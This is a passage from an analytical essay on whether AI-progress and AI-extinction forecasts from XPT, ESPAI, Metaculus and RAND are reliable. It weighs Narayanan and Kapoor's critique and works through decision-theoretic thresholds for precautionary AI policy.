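In their short-range forecasts, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. That may be a reason to trust their 0.38% for extinction by 2100 less than the AI experts' 3%, though short-range accuracy may not be a good guide to long-range accuracy.

A reader who began by trusting the two groups equally would have averaged these figures to 1.7%. Applying the full weight of the four AI results, which favour the experts by somewhere between 4 to 1 and 65 to 1, would raise her estimate to between 2.4% and 3.0%. That is the largest increase these results could justify, and it assumes that whoever was right about MMLU scores is equally likely to be right about extinction.

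The XPT's organisers sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and compared the groups' estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. Short-range skill could still be relevant to long-range questions, because 38 partly dependent questions measure skill poorly and the noise would hide a modest link. But nobody can currently use the short-range scores to decide whose long-run estimates are more credible.

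Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found a similar result for timelines. Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what high scores lead to. Epoch AI likewise notes that large gains on benchmarks may or may not lead to broader effects on society.

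Short-range errors are more useful when they concern something the long-range forecast depends on. The XPT's results are good evidence that many forecasters in 2022 underestimated language models, and anyone whose HLMI date rested on that underestimate should move it earlier. The results don't justify shortening every forecast by the same factor, because among the 2016 tasks, language tasks came earlier than forecast while robotics tasks came later.

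HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it arrives only when they can do the last one. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to match people at written work by 2035 and at physical work by 2047. If AI matches people at written work in 2028 instead, her date for HLMI is still 2047. That date moves only if AI that writes code and does research also speeds up work on robots, which none of the scored questions tested.

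## Whether these probabilities should guide policy

Governments have to make decisions about AI long before anyone can score a forecast of HLMI or human extinction. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should leave extinction forecasts out of those decisions. They don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they object to a state using them to restrict what people may do.

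Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes a reason to the people it restricts. A ban on the open release of AI models, for example, would take a benefit away from companies and users. "Forecasters say 10%" is a weak reason for the ban unless the forecasters can explain where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor accept two kinds of explanation, past cases and a model of the world that people have grounds to trust.

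### Past cases, models and guesses

Car insurers estimate probabilities from past accidents. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which accidents they count, which is good enough for setting premiums. A probability can also rest on evidence when nobody has seen the event. Asteroid researchers, for example, have never observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have recorded. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide.

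Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have neither kind of support. The proposed comparisons, such as extinct animals and the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some models estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but they don't address loss of control. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and in the XPT the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

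They are largely right about the evidence, but policymakers do sometimes use experts' degrees of belief. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that Cooke's elicitation method was a key aid to decisions during the volcanic eruption on Montserrat. However, volcanologists could draw on other eruptions, and Cooke's method includes test questions, which ESPAI lacks. Montserrat is therefore a precedent only for using tested expert beliefs in policy.

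Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker where it places the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but this judgement is about the same unprecedented event and has no more past cases or theory behind it than the forecasts they reject. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the essay and asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

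Forecasts of near-term milestones do much better on the same test. Forecasters can use last year's benchmark scores as a precedent for next year's, and they soon find out whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts but complain that the outcomes are either vague or trivial. For example, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy.

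Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are more like forecasts of extinction than forecasts of benchmark scores, because they can't draw on past cases or a tested model. Anyone who distrusts a "5% chance of extinction" for this reason should be almost as wary of a "50% chance of HLMI by 2047".

### Can a record expose exaggerated fears?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate rare risks, so a good record can't make up for failing to explain a number. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it, and G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. They call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable", because to be 95% confident of seeing F outscore G, we would need about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, or a hundred million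 under a logarithmic score.

That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, most of them not rare, so luck on ordinary questions outweighs the small difference on rare ones. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. Simply counting how many events happen also works. Suppose G gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens. If her 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

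Nobody has 300 resolved questions about rare AI disasters, and a good record on other rare events might not carry over. So we can't currently tell whether extinction forecasts are exaggerated. The obstacle is a lack of suitable questions, not a flaw in scoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at 0% happens, gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the higher end of her range. But she does best by reporting the mean, as they correctly note in a footnote. Suppose she finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible. The mean is 3.4%, far above the median of 0.1%. Expected losses depend on the mean, so someone weighing costs against benefits needs that figure, even though it may look inflated.

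### What the numbers are good for

Defenders of these forecasts reply that critics have probabilities too, but express them in words such as "negligible" or "not urgent", which people interpret differently. Morgan (2014) likewise considers purely verbal descriptions of uncertainty inadequate in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, a standard reference on using expert judgement in public policy.

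Stating beliefs as numbers can also expose contradictions that words would hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it is one in 100,000, ten times her total. The contradiction would have been harder to notice if she had called the extinction risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely", and said that she would worry if the attack happened.

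Stating probabilities as numbers also leaves a record that can be used to hold forecasters to account. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January, then rose to 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Readers can compare those figures with what commentators wrote in the same weeks. For AI, this is possible only for nearer events, since nobody could hold a forecaster to account after extinction.

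Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects more radically that a personal probability of doom can't be wrong. If someone says 30% and AI turns out well, she can point to the other 70%. But that is true of any single forecast, including a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. The institute's better argument is that people call the number a rough heuristic when challenged, then multiply it by the value of humanity's future as though it were a measurement.

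Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, gives two reasons in AI Impacts' methodology FAQ for listening to researchers' guesses even if they are unreliable forecasts. The first is that the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. This is her stronger reason, because the survey measures opinions directly and so would disprove the claim even if the researchers' guesses were worthless as predictions. The worry isn't necessarily about literal extinction, since Grace notes that some respondents wrote about other risks.

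Grace's second reason is that policy always rests on guesses about the future. A government is betting on a technology's benefits and harms whether it rushes the technology or regulates it carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice not to restrict AI development is a bet too. But this doesn't show that policy should rest on the researchers' guess. Grace thinks many fairly well-informed people will often guess better than whoever happens to be making the decision. That is plausible for what AI will be able to do, but less so for how governments and companies will respond, which AI researchers don't study.

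Grace would treat the survey probabilities as rough estimates and as a reason for urgent, more dedicated analysis. She doesn't recommend acting on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore aggregate figures from surveys.

### When a precaution pays

How much precision a policymaker needs depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. Without the precaution the expected loss is *pL*, so the precaution pays when *pL* > *C*, or

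*p* > *C*/*L*.

As an illustration, suppose the possible loss is $1,000 billion and the two estimates of its probability are 0.4% (roughly the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction) and 5% (the usual ESPAI median). These figures are only illustrative because the two groups answered different questions. ESPAI's questions included disempowerment and mostly had no end date.

| | If *p* is 0.4% | If *p* is 5% |
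|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | $4 billion | $50 billion |
| Precaution costs $1 billion (threshold 0.1%) | Worth it | Worth it |
| Precaution costs $20 billion (threshold 2%) | Not worth it | Worth it |

The superforecasters' and researchers' estimates differ by a factor of twelve, but both support taking the cheap precaution. They lead to different recommendations on the expensive one, and the survey gives no basis for choosing between them. The case for the cheap precaution also assumes that the true probability isn't far below both estimates. It would fail if the probability were about 1 in 15 million, as the public's "1 in X" answers suggest.

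The example also assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevents only a fraction *e* of the risk, the threshold rises to *C*/(*eL*). At *e* = 10%, the cheap precaution needs a probability above 1%, so the 0.4% estimate no longer justifies it. The expensive one needs more than 20%, which is above both estimates. If a precaution increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, *e* is negative and no probability justifies it. Two people who agree on 5% can therefore favor opposite policies because they disagree about *e*, which ESPAI's headline questions don't cover.

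It isn't clear what *p* stands for either. It should be the probability without the precaution, but respondents may already have assumed that companies and governments will take some precautions. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to explain the problem. If we were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of extinction from one would be about zero, yet that would be no reason to stop preparing to deflect them. We can imagine doing nothing about asteroids, but it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

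Finally, the example assigns the loss a finite value and assumes that only the average outcome matters. Some people count every future life that extinction would prevent, which makes *L* so large that the threshold is practically zero. Almost any estimate then justifies almost any precaution, so a survey is pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because even a tiny chance of eternal loss outweighs everything else. But an enormous *L* also gives more weight to any small chance that the precaution itself makes extinction more likely. The decision then depends on whether the precaution raises or lowers the risk overall, which the survey doesn't measure.

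### Ranges and robust choice

Narayanan and Kapoor remark that a forecaster's true belief tends to be a wide range. Theories of imprecise probability represent such a belief as an interval or a set of probabilities. If the range is 0.4% to 5%, the $1 billion precaution is worth its cost throughout the range, while one costing $100 billion is not, because its threshold is 10%. The $20 billion precaution is worth its cost at only some probabilities in the range, so the decision remains open, which at least reflects the uncertainty in the evidence.

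A government still has to decide, so it needs a rule for which probability in the range to use. It would buy the $20 billion precaution if it used the highest, but not if it used the lowest. Putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions amounts to using the lowest. That may be right for a measure that limits people's freedom, but it is a choice about who should bear the risk of a mistake, which evidence about AI can't settle.

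Robust choice is another approach, developed for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities. The planner looks for a policy that does tolerably well in every plausible case, rather than the best policy for one estimate. One version compares regrets, meaning how much worse each policy does in each case than the best policy for that case. Suppose the loss is still $1,000 billion, $1 billion spent on testing AI systems would prevent 40% of the risk, and a $20 billion restriction would prevent 90%.

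| Policy | Expected total cost if *p* is 0.4% | Expected total cost if *p* is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $4 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| Testing | $3.4 billion | $31 billion | $6 billion |
| Restriction | $20.4 billion | $25 billion | $17 billion |

Testing has the smallest largest regret, although restriction is better if the risk is 5%. But if we extend the range to 20%, doing nothing costs $200 billion, testing $121 billion and restriction $40 billion. The largest regret for testing rises to $81 billion, and restriction becomes the robust choice. Someone still has to decide which probabilities are plausible, and people who disagree about the estimate will probably disagree about that too.

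Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is stricter. They want policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Insurance would fail this standard, and so does testing in the example, unless it brings some other benefit, such as catching ordinary faults, because it would waste $1 billion if the risk were zero.

Cosmos Institute points out that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a headline probability for the next pandemic. It recommends backing several approaches, starting with cheap and reversible measures, and demanding visible milestones before spending more. This is sensible, but it still relies partly on probabilities. A cheap measure is attractive because it is worth funding even when the risk is fairly low, but whoever pays for it must still think the risk is high enough to justify the expense.

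### Confidence apart from likelihood

Climate scientists have rules to keep a weakly supported number from looking like a strong one. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set them out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Together these ratings determine their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high. Likelihood, the probability of an outcome, has a separate scale, which authors should use only when their confidence is high or very high.

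When evidence is limited and agreement is low, writers following the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty report that without giving a probability. The guidance also forbids using "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. Many people who answer 50% in a survey may mean only that they don't know.

In the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, Mastrandrea and colleagues list a formal quantitative survey of experts among the acceptable sources for a probability distribution, provided confidence is high. Confidence isn't high for extinction from AI, where "limited evidence, low agreement" seems a fair description. A report in the IPCC's style could still state with high confidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but it would not give a probability for extinction itself.

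Leaving out the number is a problem because the IPCC's likelihood terms don't indicate what a policymaker should do. A 5% chance is "very unlikely" on its scale, which sounds safe to ignore, but 5% was enough to justify the $20 billion precaution. The IPCC's guidance partly addresses this by encouraging authors to describe unlikely outcomes with very large consequences, in numbers where possible and in words otherwise. An AI report could follow that guidance by publishing the full spread of expert answers with "limited evidence, low agreement" beside it.

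Morgan says that expert elicitation should build on the best available research, and that organisers should undertake it only when that research won't give decision-makers enough knowledge in time. AI policy meets the second condition. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* likewise calls formal elicitation one of the only options when policy can't wait for conclusive evidence.

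ESPAI falls further short of the rest of the standard. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines elicitation as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments" from experts about their own domain. A researcher who spends less than a minute on each number hasn't reasoned carefully, and human extinction is outside the domain of someone who designs vision systems. Narrower questions would suit such researchers better. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking about quantities that experts might observe directly. For AI, those might include how often a safety test fails to catch a known fault.

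### Surveys beside models, trends and scenarios

RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared expert surveys with other methods in its 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.

| Method | What it gave | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 | Depends on wording; no record on AGI |
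| Forecasting sites | AGI around 2033 (Metaculus, early 2026) | Easier definition of AGI |
| Models based on computing power | 2050 in an influential 2020 model; around 2030 with newer data | Small changes in assumptions move the date by decades |
| Extending current trends | AI doing week-long projects by the late 2020s, or sooner | Can't foresee a breakthrough or a plateau |

RAND's reviewers rate specific dates from any of these methods as weak signals, but they rate the general shift toward earlier dates as a strong one because it appears across several methods. They are rating consistency and independence, not accuracy. The strong rating still seems generous, because the same new AI systems influence surveys, forecasting sites and models. The reviewers also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and can make the same mistakes.

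The reviewers recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would matter greatly. For AI, the reviewers favour investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government expertise and the ability to test AI systems. Other policies depend on the date. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if transformative AI is coming soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't.

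Different policies also need different triggers. The reviewers would tie security measures to what AI can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells it, and help for workers to observed effects on jobs and wages. But an unemployment scheme takes time to build, so a government has to start before the job losses appear. If the forecasts of the fastest progress are right, much of this preparation would still come too late.

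The review gives arguments for and against planning around early dates. Being unprepared could be disastrous, whereas preparing too soon mostly means having built some useful institutions early. But badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. It adds that people can use the threat of catastrophe to defend almost any level of spending, which is the Pascal's wager problem again.

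Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. An alarming forecast may lead a government to take precautions, and if the disaster then doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong. An optimistic forecast may attract money and talent that speed up AI progress.

RAND's reviewers also observe that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment. ESPAI already assigns question versions at random, so it could ask one group for the probability of disaster if governments adopt a specified testing regime, and another for the probability if they don't. The difference would estimate how much risk the regime removes, which is missing from the threshold calculation. It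 would still be a difference between two sets of opinions, and when the probabilities are only a few per cent, rounding to the nearest five percentage points could easily hide it.
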